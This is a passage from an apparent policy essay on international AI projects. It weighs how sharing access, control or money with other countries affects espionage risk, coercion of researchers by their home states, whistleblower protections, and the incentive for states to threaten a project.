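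A country can receive benefits without sending anyone into the project's laboratory. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. Giving a rival chips or training methods is the riskiest option. It narrows the leader's advantage, which in some models of competition could lead the country behind to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Access over the internet is safer, because the project can restrict what users do and cut them off. Sharing money reveals nothing about the weights, although the recipient can spend it on chips.

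Shared control falls in between. A government needs to know what a model does to vote sensibly on its release, but officials can learn that without a copy of the weights.

Goldstein and Salib instead reply that leaks between geopolitical rivals "are a feature" when the rivals need to advance together. That is true only of what the partners have agreed to share. A leak to a third country or a criminal group would be as harmful as before. Either partner could also use the joint laboratory's ideas in a secret national programme. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to prevent this by being the best in the world, but a secret programme with all the laboratory's ideas and some of its own might pull ahead.

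### Whether the money reaches the researcher

If the project paid China $10 billion a year, an equal share for each person would be about $7, and the government might not distribute the money. Dennis and colleagues warn that paying through governments raises concerns about transparency and political interference, while paying people directly lets outsiders decide how to distribute money within a country. Either way, an equal share would be trivial to a well-paid AI researcher.

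The payment could still influence him through his patriotism, if he believed that spying would put his country's share at risk. But many spies volunteer, according to the American data. If a country could lose its good standing because of one volunteer, a single aggrieved engineer could wreck the arrangement. If one volunteer couldn't affect his country's standing, he would have no reason to worry about its share. Forethought's draft withdraws benefits for cyberattacks "or other aggressive action", but it is unclear whether that includes accepting secrets from a volunteer.

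A more workable rule would judge the state by how it treated the volunteer. The state would keep its benefits if it reported him and lose them if it took his files. But a state that took the files wouldn't admit it. Scher lists sting operations as a way to catch researchers willing to join a banned project. A similar operation could send a false volunteer to a foreign intelligence service to see what it did. That might start the quarrel the payment was meant to prevent, so a project would probably do better to pay researchers personally as well and expect little from the state's share.

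### When the home state gives the orders

A government might threaten to harm a researcher's parents unless he copies files for it. In the model, the harm he expects from refusing is added to c + r, and it could easily exceed any salary. Coercion was rarely the main motive in Herbig's data on American spies, but those data are weak evidence about a foreign national whose family lives under the government making the threat.

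A researcher under pressure needs protection and a safe way to report the approach. To expose secret AI projects, Scher proposes anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modelled on a programme run by the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same protections would suit the researcher, though asylum helps only relatives who can get out of the country.

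Some verification schemes would make things worse for a researcher whose country of origin is threatening his family. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee interviews with him to guard against misconduct, but a researcher under such a threat could hardly report it in those interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China interview people who used to work on restricted research and monitor their employment. A project that used such interviews would need a separate, private channel for complaints about either government.

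A state can also act openly. Forethought mentions that governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, and a researcher who obeyed such a ban would take his tacit knowledge home. The payment to the state matters in this case, because the state would weigh the transfer against the benefits it would lose. If its leaders thought the technology would decide the balance of power, probably only the threat of exclusion from AI trade could restrain them, and only if other countries enforced the exclusion.

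### Whether rewards invite threats

Paying those who could harm a project gives others a reason to become able to harm it. Forethought's own account of why the United States would agree to share control relies partly on allies threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell to China instead, or start a rival programme. Forethought adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. Other governments would notice that they could gain from having a programme to give up.

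A fixed formula reduces this incentive. Under Forethought's, for example, no country could increase its share by building something dangerous. The drawback is that most of the money would go to countries that couldn't have stolen the weights or built a competitor anyway.

A project that made a generous counter-offer to everyone who reported a foreign approach would encourage employees to seek out such approaches. Paying people according to their jobs avoids this. Rewards for exposing spies could similarly tempt people to make false accusations, so the project should pay only after independently confirming the report.

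The leading state can make threats too. Dennis and colleagues worry that countries will come to depend on foreign AI for growth and public services, and that its owners will then threaten to cut them off to win concessions on other matters. An inclusion payment can't simply remove this danger, because its conditional part deters only if someone has the power to withdraw it. A patriotic researcher might see that power as a reason to help his country build its own system, which would raise c. It would help if an independent body decided when a country had lost its share, but in Forethought's draft this is a major decision, so the United States and the other founding members could make it on their own.
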